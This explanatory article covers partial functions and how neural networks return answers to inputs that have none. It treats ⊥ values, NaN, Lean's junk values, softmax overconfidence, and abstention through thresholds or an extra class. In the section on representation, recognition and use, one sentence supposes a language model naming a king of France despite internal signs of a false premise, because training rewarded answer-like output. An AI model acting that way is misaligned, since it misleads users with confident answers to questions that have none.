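# Total functions and partial tasks: how neural networks handle questions that have no answer

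## Partial functions and how they are made total

Some inputs to a task have no correct answer. One divided by zero has no value. A photograph of a chair has no correct label in a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. No name correctly answers "Who was king of France in 1950?", because France was a republic that year. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current image classifiers and chatbots, still returns an output for inputs like these. This mismatch is partly an engineering matter and partly an old mathematical question about what to do with a function at the points where it has no value.

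A partial function is a rule that gives a value for some inputs and none for the others. Its domain of definition is the set of inputs for which it has a value. A total function gives a value for every input. Addition of real numbers is total, but division is partial because its domain of definition includes only the pairs (x, y) in which y is not zero. The usual notation is A → B for a total function from a set A to a set B, and A ⇀ B for a partial one. Whether a function is total depends on the set of inputs. The square root, for example, is partial on the real numbers but total on the nonnegative ones.

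A total extension of a partial function is a total function that agrees with it wherever the partial function has a value. Division has infinitely many total extensions. Setting x/0 to 0 for every x gives one, setting it to 37 gives another, and the definition of division gives no reason to prefer either. Sorting photographs into cats and dogs is partial in the same sense, because a photograph of a chair has no correct label. A classifier with two possible outputs that labels every cat and dog correctly has computed a total extension of the task, and its label for the chair depends on how training happened to go.

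### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For a photograph, the input list holds the brightness of each pixel in each colour. For text, software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. The numbers then pass through a series of layers. A simple layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, adds a list of numbers b, and replaces any negative result with zero: h = max(0, Wx + b). Training adjusts W and b until the outputs fit the training examples. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. A cat-or-dog classifier has two logits. A language model has one for every token in its vocabulary, and it writes by choosing one token after another.

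Multiplication, addition and the maximum of two numbers are total, and a chain of total functions is total. So the network turns any list of numbers of the right length into a list of scores, whether or not the photograph shows an animal. Some steps involve division, and designers keep the divisor away from zero. Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. An input of the wrong shape, such as a photograph with too few pixels, usually triggers an error message, but the photograph of the chair has as many pixels as the photograph of the cat, so it doesn't trigger this error.

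### Undefined and unknown

Inputs that lack a good answer come in several kinds, and a remedy for one need not help with another.

| Case | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structurally undefined | 1/0, or the fourth item of a three-item list | The input breaks a formal rule of the operation |
| False premise | "Who was king of France in 1950?" | The question presupposes something untrue |
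| Out of scope | A chair, for a cat-or-dog classifier | The right description is not among the allowed outputs |
| Evidence missing | A passage that gives a train's departure time, with the question of when it arrived | The task is to answer from the passage, and the passage does not settle the matter |
| Unknown | The birthday of someone whom the training data never mention | A correct ordinary answer exists, and the model lacks it |

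Only the unknown birthday has a correct ordinary answer. The other four inputs are undefined, which means that no ordinary answer is correct, whatever the model knows. The number π gives an example of each case. Nobody knows the digit in place 10^100 of its decimal expansion, but that digit exists, and a guess has about one chance in ten of being right. π has no last digit, because its expansion never ends, so any guess at one is wrong. An answerer who knew everything could give the digit in place 10^100 but still could not give a last digit.

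Whether an input has a correct answer depends on the task. If the list of labels included "chair", the chair would have a correct label. If the passage included a sentence giving the arrival time, the question about the train would have an answer, but the longer passage would be a new input. A model trained on the railway timetable may be able to supply the arrival time, but the original passage still does not contain it. An unfamiliar input can also have a correct answer. A child's crayon drawing of a cat may be unlike any of the training photographs (that is, out-of-distribution), but "cat" is still the right label for it.

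A function's domain of definition is partly a matter of choice, which is an objection to treating undefinedness as a fact. The computer scientist Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, recalls learning that 0⁰ was undefined and then being shocked to find Donald Knuth using 0⁰ = 1 in *The Art of Computer Programming*. Knuth's convention simplified his work and could not conflict with other books, because they left 0⁰ undefined. But the choice belongs to whoever sets the task, and once they have made it, the same inputs are undefined for every answerer.

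### Adding a value that means "undefined"

The most direct way to make a partial function total is to enlarge its set of outputs. Given a partial function f from A to B, we add a new element ⊥, read "bottom", to B. The total function sends an input a to f(a) if f is defined at a, and to ⊥ otherwise. No information is lost, because the domain of definition is exactly the set of inputs that do not go to ⊥. Partial functions from A to B therefore correspond one-to-one with total functions from A to B ∪ {⊥}. The entry *partial map classifier* in nLab, a collaborative mathematics wiki, gives the construction in general form.

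Suppose someone sorts three photographs using two labels and may leave any photograph unlabelled. There are three choices for each photograph, so there are 3³ = 27 ways to treat the set. A classifier that must always choose one of the two labels can match only 2³ = 8 of these, however long it is trained. Adding a third output for "no label" lets it match the other 19 as well.

Many programming languages offer the construction as an option type. A value of type "option of B" is either an element of B in a wrapper or the special value none. Inoue (2025) opened a discussion titled *Lean does not panic when division by zero* among users of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. There Kenny Lau used an option type to write an exact division of whole numbers, which returns none if the divisor is zero or leaves a remainder. For 10 divided by each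 whole number from 0 to 10, it returns a quotient for 1, 2, 5 and 10, and none for the other seven divisors.

The next step is harder because the result is no longer a number. To add 1 to it, a program must first open the wrapper and handle the case where it is empty. Lau then used the same style to write the simple statement that √(1 + √2) is greater than zero. The inner root had to be unwrapped before the outer one could use it, and Lau noted that even "<" would need a new meaning. Lau advised against using options throughout Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

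Another approach builds ⊥ into the arithmetic, so that it passes through calculations without any unwrapping. Bergstra and Ponse (2014), in *Division by Zero in Common Meadows*, and Bergstra and Tucker (2023), in *A Complete Finite Axiomatisation of the Equational Theory of Common Meadows*, study number systems of this sort. These systems start with a field, such as the rational numbers, in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. They then add ⊥ and set x/0 = ⊥. ⊥ is also absorptive, meaning that x + ⊥ = ⊥, x · ⊥ = ⊥ and −⊥ = ⊥, so an error anywhere in a calculation makes the final result ⊥.

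Adding ⊥ breaks some familiar laws of algebra. The laws x − x = 0 and x · 0 = 0 fail when x is ⊥, because x occurs only on the left, so the left side becomes ⊥ while the right side stays 0. Bergstra and Tucker prove that an equation still holds after ⊥ is added if the same variables occur on both sides. For example, x + y = y + x still holds, because setting x or y to ⊥ turns both sides into ⊥.

*The solutions to single-variable polynomials, implemented and verified in Lean* (2022) describes a propagating error value with a different drawback. In its rational numbers, a fraction with denominator zero is an undefined value, and any equation with an undefined value on one side counts as true. Lemmas then need no conditions about zero denominators, but equality is no longer transitive. For example, if c is undefined, then 1 = c and c = 2 both hold, but 1 = 2 does not.

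The floating-point format, which most neural networks use for their arithmetic, has for decades included a value for undefined results called NaN, short for "not a number". Operations such as 0/0 produce NaN, whereas 1/0 gives infinity. Luau's *divide_by_zero*, a page of documentation for a scripting language, recommends writing 0/0 to obtain NaN. Nearly every operation on a NaN gives another NaN, so it spreads much as ⊥ does. It is also unequal to itself, which programmers use to detect it. But NaN doesn't help with the chair, because a photograph of a chair is a list of ordinary numbers and every step of the network's arithmetic on them has an ordinary result.

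### Returning an ordinary value and checking a condition

Every function in Lean is total. Mathlib gives many functions an arbitrary value outside their natural domain, which its users call a junk value. In Lean, x/0 = 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 when the numbers are natural numbers.

Defining 1/0 as 0 does not lead to a proof that 1 = 0. Such a proof would multiply both sides of 1/0 = 0 by 0, which makes the right side 0. Turning the left side, (1/0) · 0, into 1 would require the law (x/y) · y = x, but in Lean that law has the condition y ≠ 0. The general reason, Paulson explains, is that "/" in such a system stands for a function that gives the ordinary quotient if the divisor is not zero, and 0 if it is. That function exists, so theorems about it are true statements about it, and theorems that do not mention division are as safe as they were before. Logicians call such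 a definition conservative.

The convention also saves work because the laws (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd) and (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z hold without conditions, as Paulson points out, although x/x = 1 still requires x ≠ 0. But the schoolbook rule a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd) fails at b = 0. By Lean's convention, 1/0 + 1/2 is 1/2, while the rule gives 2/0, which is 0. If 1/0 is ⊥ instead, both sides are ⊥ and the rule holds. Bergstra and Tucker consider such results a strong argument for ⊥. Nested fractions always reduce to a single fraction with an error element, but not always with 1/0 = 0.

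Lean users have disagreed about whether to hide junk values. *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (Voss, 2023) proposed hiding them to block proofs of oddities such as 1 − 2 = 3 − 6, which holds in the natural numbers because both sides are 0. Gabriel Ebner replied that this would not block every such proof. Even with the value hidden, a/b is still a number when b is zero, so one can prove that (a/b)² + 1 is positive. Others opposed hiding the values because well-chosen junk values let them avoid many side conditions. Voss came to agree with them about subtraction.

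Junk values can lead people to think they have proved more than they have. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a library in which AI agents wrote the Lean code. The lemma concerns two subspaces U and V of a Hilbert space, a kind of geometric space that may have infinitely many dimensions. If U is finite-dimensional and has fewer dimensions than V, then V contains a nonzero vector at right angles to everything in U. The formal version measured both dimensions with a Mathlib function that returns 0 for any infinite-dimensional space. No dimension is smaller than 0, so the condition could never hold for an infinite-dimensional V, and the formal lemma did not cover that case. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the weaker lemma is true. The group's automatic test for empty statements would not have caught the problem,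 since the condition can hold when V is finite-dimensional. The group rewrote the lemma with a measure of dimension that has no junk value for infinite-dimensional spaces.

It is harder to say how common such slips are. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI theorem provers. Across 13 released versions containing 10,318 problems, their program raised 1,518 warnings about a division, remainder or inverse without a visible guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. This is only a loose upper bound on the number of slips, because the versions overlap heavily and the program also warns when a guarantee exists in a form it cannot recognise.

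A junk value can also be as far as possible from the right answer. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) needed a definition of relative entropy, a measure of how much one quantum state differs from another. The usual formula is undefined for some pairs of states, and Mathlib's conventions would suggest a value of 0 there. But 0 is the value for two identical states, and physicists assign these pairs an infinite relative entropy. The project chose to allow infinity as a value, which made the algebra clumsier because ∞ − ∞ and ∞ · 0 do not follow the usual rules. But the fuller definition let the project's members catch an error that the version with 0 would have hidden.

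A two-label classifier that returns "cat" for a photograph of a chair is like Lean returning 0 for 1/0. Both give an output where there is no correct answer, but the classifier lacks the safeguards that make this harmless in Lean. Mathlib documents its junk values. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (2025) explains that users also keep the condition separate from the value, which lets them recover the domain of definition. They could not recover it from the value alone, since 0/5 and 5/0 are both 0. And anyone who applies a theorem that needs y ≠ 0 must prove that y ≠ 0 before the checker accepts the step. Nobody has to prove that a photograph shows an animal before acting on the label "cat". The software writer Wayne, who defends 1/0 = 0 as mathematics, warns in *divide by zero* that what is good for a theorem prover isn't necessarily good for a programming language. The warning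 seems to apply even more to a classifier.

### Narrowing the input

One can also restrict the inputs without changing the outputs. A partial function on A is total on its domain of definition, so division becomes total if its second argument must be nonzero. A rich enough type system can enforce this. Paulson traces the idea to AUTOMATH, Nicolaas de Bruijn's early proof-checking system, where division could take three arguments: two numbers and a proof that the divisor is not zero. De Bruijn soon found that he also needed a rule to make all such proofs interchangeable, because x/y must not depend on which proof someone supplies.

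zaa (2018), in *Partial functions*, asked Lean's users whether mathematics needs partial functions at all. Mario Carneiro answered that there are two ways to make one total without losing information: push the condition into the input, or push it into the output. Informal mathematics generally prefers the input. Mathlib mostly does neither and relies on junk values, and the reason is labour. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the same community's discussions, suggested an exercise to anyone who doubts this: write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with a division that accepts only invertible divisors. The writer has to supply evidence that 3 is invertible, that 5 is, and that the sum of the two fractions is. Carneiro added that Lean's tools for rewriting formulas often fail on expressions with proofs inside them.

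In the discussion that Voss began, Reid Barton disagreed that the labour settles the question. He argued that a person who writes x/y nearly always needs to know that y is nonzero anyway, so they might as well pass that fact to the function, where automatic tools can find it later. Barton thought the prevailing wisdom on this was "just wrong" and did not expect it to change.

AI may be changing the practice of making partial functions total. Clason and colleagues now define each new function only on its natural domain. This makes proofs longer, but they call the extra length "of little consequence" because AI agents write the proofs. One of their examples is the Moore–Penrose inverse, an operation that finds the best approximate solution of an equation that may have no exact one. For some data, not even a best approximation exists. The AI agents' first version returned 0 for such data, and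 every later use of the operation needed a condition to exclude them. The current version is undefined for such data. The change took the agents several hours of computing time.

Narrowing a neural network's input means placing a filter in front of the network. For division, the filter only has to check whether y is zero. For the classifier, it has to reject every photograph that shows neither a cat nor a dog, and nobody can write that condition as a formula. The filter would probably have to be another neural network, which would also have to return an output for every photograph.

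### Representation, recognition and use

A neural network can represent "undefined" if its set of possible outputs includes one that means "no answer exists". If the set lacks such an output, an engineer can add it. For example, a cat-or-dog classifier can be given a third output for "neither". The classifier is still a total function, computed by the same multiplications and additions as before, and it can match a partial task exactly. A language model does not need the extra output because it produces text, which can include "France had no king in 1950".

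Three separate questions arise about any model that faces undefined inputs. The first is representation, or whether the model has an output that means "undefined". The second is recognition, or whether it can distinguish the inputs that call for that output. The third is use, or whether it gives that output for those inputs. A model can have the output and still fail at recognition or use.

Any of the three can fail on its own. A classifier with a third output that is trained only on cats and dogs has nothing to teach it when to use that output. A classifier with two outputs might carry numbers in its inner layers that separate chairs from animals quite well, and still have to print "cat" or "dog". A language model might have the words for a correction and hold internal information that marks the king of France question as faulty, but still name a king, for instance because its training rewarded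 answers that look like answers. The first failure calls for better training examples or a different internal signal, the second for a new output, and the third for a change in what training rewards.

Sending an input to ⊥ requires determining whether it lies outside the function's domain of definition. This is easy for division, where it only means checking whether the divisor is zero, but it can be harder for other functions. According to the nLab entry, unless every statement is assumed to be either true or false, adding one extra element captures only those partial functions whose domain is decidable. For some tasks no algorithm can decide the domain, so even a perfectly trained model could not correctly identify every input that lies outside it.

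A single extra output also doesn't show why an ordinary answer wasn't given. The value none in an option type is the same whether the divisor was zero or left a remainder, and a model that says "I can't answer that" may be responding to a false premise, a gap in the passage or a gap in its own knowledge. Declining to give an ordinary answer, for any reason, is called abstention. Someone who reads an abstention as "unknown" may look for the answer elsewhere, which is sensible if the question was about a person's birthday but can't help if it was about the last digit of π, because π has no last digit.

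## How a softmax output layer forces an answer

When a cat-or-dog classifier receives a photograph of a chair, its last layer produces two logits, just as it does for a photograph of a cat. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Every exponential is positive, so every class gets a probability above zero, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The program then prints the class with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and rabbit, and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the program prints "cat". Every set of logits leads to one of the three classes. Even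 if all three logits are equal, each class gets a probability of one third, and the software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the first class on the list.

### What the formula discards

Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since exp(z_k + c) = exp(c) · exp(z_k), the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example gives −8, −9 and −10. Their exponentials are about 0.000335, 0.000123 and 0.000045, which sum to about 0.000504, and the probabilities are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

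If a logit measures how well a class fits the photograph, the first photograph fits "cat" fairly well and the second fits nothing. The probabilities are the same for both, so they don't show that every class fits the second photograph badly. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) splits softmax into two steps, which makes it easy to see where this information is lost. The first step gives each class a positive score, exp(z_k), and the second divides each score by the total. The total is 11.1 for the first photograph and 0.0005 for the second, and the division removes this difference.

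Softmax discards only a shift common to all the logits. *Observation-Aligned Mask Priors for Learning Physical Fields from Authentic Occlusions* (2026) shows this by taking logarithms, which gives log p_k = z_k − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). The difference between any two logits can be recovered as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

It is less clear that the logits' common level would have been a good sign of an undefined input. *FedBARE* (2026) shows that one can change the last layer's weights to shift all of an input's logits by the same amount, which differs between inputs, without changing any softmax prediction. A loss that depends only on the probabilities is the same for both sets of weights, so training on it doesn't determine what a logit of −8 means.

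The level of the logits still carries some information in practice. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes methods that look for unfamiliar inputs by the size of the largest logit, which holds useful information that softmax loses. But unfamiliar inputs don't reliably lower the logits. The same paper cites a finding that, on large-scale data, inputs from unknown classes have larger features (the numbers in the layer just before the logits) than inputs from known ones. *COSTARR* (2025) offers the hypothesis that training gives a class small weights on features that belong to other classes, and that an unknown input with very large features can overwhelm those small weights and end up with a large logit. So a chair might push the logits up rather than down.

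### A probability that assumes a listed class

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the listed classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". This reflects what Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, call the closed-world assumption, that every input, in training or afterwards, belongs to one of a fixed list of classes. Under this assumption it makes sense to divide the whole space of possible inputs into one region per class, as a softmax classifier does. A classifier whose only classes are cat and dog must therefore assign a chair to one of them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, uses the same example and notes that the set of unknown classes has no limit.

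A softmax output is therefore best read as a conditional probability. Write s for the statement that the input x belongs to one of the listed classes. The output for class k estimates

p(k | x, s) = p(k and s | x) / p(s | x),

the probability of class k given both the input and s. Suppose a dark, blurred photograph has a 3% chance of showing a cat, a 1% chance of showing a dog and a 96% chance of showing something else. Given that it shows a cat or a dog, the probability of a cat is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. A perfectly trained classifier would return 0.75 and 0.25, and it would return the same pair for a photograph with a 75% chance of showing a cat and a 25% chance of showing a dog.

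*Latent Cognizance* (Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul, 2021) tested this reading on artificial data, for which the true probabilities could be calculated. The researchers generated points in a plane from four overlapping classes and trained a small network on three, omitting a class that lay among the others. When the omitted class made up 10% of the population, the network's outputs had a mean squared error of 0.0044 against the unconditional probabilities and 0.0017 against the conditional ones. When it made up 94%, the errors were 0.1876 and 0.0008. The outputs were clearly closer to the conditional probabilities, though this was a toy problem and all the test points came from the three trained classes.

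Even the conditional reading fails for inputs outside those classes. If a photograph certainly shows a chair, then p(s | x) is zero and the formula becomes 0/0, so there is no conditional probability for the network to estimate. Softmax still returns two numbers that look like a conditional distribution.

### What training leaves open

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a training example with correct label y, the loss is −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)). It is near zero when the correct class has probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts each logit against the gradient of the loss, which is p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_j for every other class j.

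With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and "cat" as the correct label, the gradient is −0.335 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for rabbit, so a training step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. The three numbers sum to zero, so the loss does not directly change the average of the logits. Oursland (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models*, describes this as a competition among classes, in which any gain for one must come from the rest. The gradient never reaches zero, because p_y never reaches one. Continued training on photographs that the network already classifies correctly therefore keeps pushing the correct logit further above the others.

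The total loss is a sum over the training examples, each of which has a label from the list, so a chair contributes nothing to it. Suppose two networks agree on every training photograph, but one gives the chair a 99% probability of being a cat and the other gives it 50%. Their losses are equal, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either one. The training photographs still affect the output for a chair indirectly, because they determine which features the network learns. Those features help separate cats from dogs, and a chair may happen to have some of them.

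Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) produced this failure deliberately in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, and when they showed it dogs, it classified them as trucks with high confidence. Its confidence scores for dogs overlapped entirely with those for real trucks. They also trained a larger network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs were almost the same as its features for cats, presumably because nothing in the training data required it to separate the two. A different output formula would not remove the problem in the larger network, because it is already present in the layer before the output.

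### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large class of networks become more confident as their input gets further from anything in the training data. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Once we know which numbers in a network it replaces, everything else is multiplication and addition. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and on each region it computes an affine map f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a fixed table with one row per class and a is a fixed list of numbers.

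The theorem assumes that no region's table V has two identical rows. Under this assumption, for almost every input x, the softmax probability of some class at the scaled input αx approaches 1 as α grows.

The proof follows the points αx along a straight line from the origin as α grows. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a line that leaves a region cannot return to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the line stays in one region. From there on, the network is a single affine map, and the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The rows differ, so for almost every direction x one class has the largest v_k · x, and its lead over each rival grows linearly with α. The probability of the leading class is 1/(1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over its rivals), which approaches 1 as the leads grow.

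A network with one input x and the two logits x and −x shows how quickly this happens. The first logit exceeds the second by 2x, so the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), which is 0.881 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the near-certainty at 5 would come only from extending a straight line. *Radial Prediction Layers* (Herta and Voigt, 2019) shows a similar case in two dimensions, where a network trained on points arranged in spirals gives a high probability to one spiral's class at a point far from all the spirals.

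The condition on the rows fails if, for example, ReLU sets the whole last hidden layer to zero throughout a region, because the output there is constant. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for normally trained networks. A more serious limit is that the theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel brightness lies between 0 and 1, so a photograph can't move out along a line forever, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It also doesn't cover the chair, an ordinary photograph with ordinary pixel values.

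For images, the evidence has to come from measurement. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on four standard collections and recorded the average probability of the top class:

| Trained on | Test images from the same collection | Images from another collection | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.821 (handwritten letters) | 0.463 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.732 (CIFAR-10) | 0.720 |
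| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.949 | 0.800 (SVHN) | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 0.751 | 0.570 (SVHN) | 0.614 |

The networks were less confident on images from outside their training datasets, but the drop was too small to flag those images reliably. The CIFAR-10 network assigned house numbers to one of its ten object classes with an average confidence of 80%. The group also multiplied the noise images by a growing factor until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for MNIST to 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but after the group projected the values back into it, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%.

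Those networks were small by present standards, and many current ones replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce x² from examples between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of 14 of the 15 grew without limit in both directions, roughly along straight lines. These networks output a single number, but two logits that grow at different rates would produce the same ever-increasing confidence. Rocha and colleagues restrict the claim to networks without normalisation layers. Many current classifiers have these layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network and stop them from growing.

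*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), however, finds that as inputs get further from the training data, predictions often converge on a fixed value close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. It reports this for eight data sets and for both convolutional and transformer networks. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. A network trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs would drift towards 0.7 and 0.3, which is less alarming than 0.99995, but the program would still print "cat".

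### How current classifiers do

Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers, from older convolutional networks to ConvNeXt V2 and large transformers pretrained with CLIP and DINOv2. The classifiers chose among the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For each model, they set a threshold on the top probability that 95% of ordinary ImageNet images would pass. On average, 66.5% of images from three other collections also passed, so a system that rejected everything below the threshold would still have given an answer for about two thirds of the images it should have rejected.

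Bigger models did better, with lower pass rates. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the thousand, the pass rate was 83% for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and 56% for the largest DINOv2 model. On a collection of textures, the rates were 71% and 48%. The approach failed completely on some kinds of image, such as striped textures, where the models' confidence was indistinguishable from their confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

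Another common measure is the chance that a random image from the listed classes gets a higher top probability than a random image from outside them. Guessing would score 50%. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) reports an average of 83.9% over three benchmarks. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 85.2% for an ImageNet classifier tested on clearly different images. Scores are lower on harder images. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the top probability scores 88.4% on photographs from the nature site iNaturalist but 72.1% on SSB-hard, a deliberately difficult collection.

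So the top probability does carry information about undefined inputs, but it is not good enough to rely on. Some of the poor scores may also be due to flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included one of the trained classes among its supposedly unknown images. Correcting this raised the score from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### Why an even spread does not mean "no answer"

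A softmax layer can arguably express "no answer" by giving every class the same probability. Hein and colleagues treat this as the right behaviour far from the training data, and they point out that radial basis function networks do it automatically. The logits in these networks depend on the distance to stored examples. Far from every example, all the logits approach zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to spread probability evenly across the classes when the input is noise.

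An even spread of probability is a good way to express ignorance about which class is correct, but it still implies that one of them is. For a cat-or-dog classifier, 0.5 and 0.5 is the ideal output for a photograph so blurred that the animal could equally well be either. If a photograph of a chair, which has no correct label, also gets 0.5 and 0.5, nobody can tell from the output whether the label is unknown or undefined.

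An even spread of probabilities is not a reliable sign of an undefined input in ImageNet, because ambiguous inputs are common there too. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that models were much less certain about these than about other ImageNet images. When they used uncertainty to separate these photographs from the images in ImageNet-OOD, the score was only around 60%. They say that using uncertainty this way means confusing uncertainty about which label is correct with uncertainty about whether the input belongs to any of the listed classes.

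Suppose a system has six outputs, one for each number on a fair die, and someone asks which number will come up on the next roll. The correct output is one sixth for each, and knowing more about the die wouldn't improve it. It implies that the number will be even with probability one half, and that a bet on a four at ten to one is worth taking. Suppose instead that the die stays in its box, and someone asks which number came up. No number did, so the probability that an even number came up is zero, and a bet on a four can't win. The two questions call for different beliefs and actions, but because the six probabilities must sum to one, the system has no better output for the second question than one sixth each.

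With a seventh output for "no number came up", the first question gets one sixth for each number and 0 for the seventh output, while the second gets 0 for each number and 1 for the seventh. (Softmax can get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them.) The seventh output can also represent doubt about whether there was a roll. If there is a 40% chance that the die never left the box, each number gets 0.1 and the seventh output gets 0.4. With only six outputs, all three cases get one sixth for each number.

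## Output layers that can report that no class applies

An ordinary softmax layer cannot report that no class applies. An engineer can add this output by setting a minimum confidence, adding an extra class, scoring each class separately, or having the classifier return a set of labels that may be empty. Whether the right inputs receive that output depends on what the underlying score measures. If it measures only how unusual an input is, the classifier will accept 1/0, which is undefined but looks much like 1/2. It will also reject a crayon drawing of a cat, even though the drawing has a correct label.

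### A minimum confidence

The cheapest design keeps the softmax classifier and prints the top class only if its probability reaches a threshold. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for machines that read printed characters, gives the best threshold. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1, and declining to answer costs d, a number between 0 and 1. If class k is correct with probability p_k, printing k has an expected cost of 1 − p_k. The cheapest class to print is therefore the most probable one, at an expected cost of 1 − p_max. Declining is cheaper if d is less than 1 − p_max, so the program should decline when

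p_max < 1 − d.

For the photograph with probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for rabbit, the program should decline if d is 0.2, because the threshold is then 0.8. If d is 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 and the program should print "cat". With K classes, the top probability is never below 1/K, so a program that follows the rule never declines if d is 1 − 1/K or more. With two classes, it always answers if the penalty for declining is at least half the penalty for a mistake.

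People often know what error rate they can accept but not how much harm a refusal does. In selective prediction, they rank test inputs by confidence and use the results to choose a threshold that meets that error rate. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 test photographs, and 7 of those mistakes are among the 20 photographs with the lowest confidence. Declining those 20 reduces coverage to 80% and lowers the error rate on the photographs it still labels from 10% to 3.75% (3 of 80).

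This works only if mistakes tend to get lower confidence than correct answers. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared confidence scores from eleven language models that sorted texts into listed classes. They measured the chance that a correct label gets a higher score than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 for a useless score. Scores calculated from the models' token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77, while confidence stated in words or derived from repeated sampling reached only 0.57 to 0.66.

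In Chow's derivation, p_k is the probability that class k is correct. A softmax output has that meaning only if one of the listed classes is correct. For the dark, blurred photograph, which has only a 4% chance of showing a cat or a dog, a perfectly trained softmax classifier still gives "cat" a probability of 0.75. If d is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so the program prints "cat" and is right 3% of the time.

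Chow's reasoning is sound, but the softmax probabilities leave out u, the chance that no listed class is correct. The chance that the top class is correct is (1 − u) · p_max, which is 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03 for the blurred photograph. This is far below the 0.7 threshold, so a program given u would decline to answer. Applying a threshold to the softmax output can't recover u.

A confidence threshold suits ambiguous inputs, which have a correct answer but too little evidence to determine it. It also rejects some inputs that belong to no class, but only when the network spreads the probability across several classes. In Li and colleagues' tests, most images from outside the known classes passed the threshold.

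### An extra class

Another design adds a class for "none of these". In its simplest form, the extra class has a fixed logit of 0. Since exp(0) = 1, its probability is

p_none = 1 / (1 + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

If a photograph produces logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit, an extra class with its logit fixed at 0 gets a probability of 1/12.107, or 0.083. If another photograph produces logits of −8, −9 and −10, the extra class gets 0.9995. Ordinary softmax over the three animals gives both photographs the same probabilities because it depends only on the differences between the logits. The extra class distinguishes them because softmax then also compares the animal logits with a fixed value.

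The extra output still needs its own training examples. If every training photograph shows a cat, a dog or a rabbit, training only lowers the probability of "none". With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the correct label "cat", the gradients for the three ordinary logits now sum to −0.083 instead of zero, so a training step raises their average. No example trains the network to lower all three, so a photograph of a chair produces low logits only by chance.

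A fixed logit can also fail far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that the logits of a ReLU network eventually follow straight lines as the input grows. If any of them rises, it eventually far exceeds the fixed logit of 0. In the small network with one input x and logits x and −x, the extra class gets a probability of 0.333 at x = 0, 0.245 at x = 1 and 0.007 at x = 5. Making the extra logit trainable doesn't solve this, because it also eventually follows a straight line, and an ordinary class's logit may rise faster.

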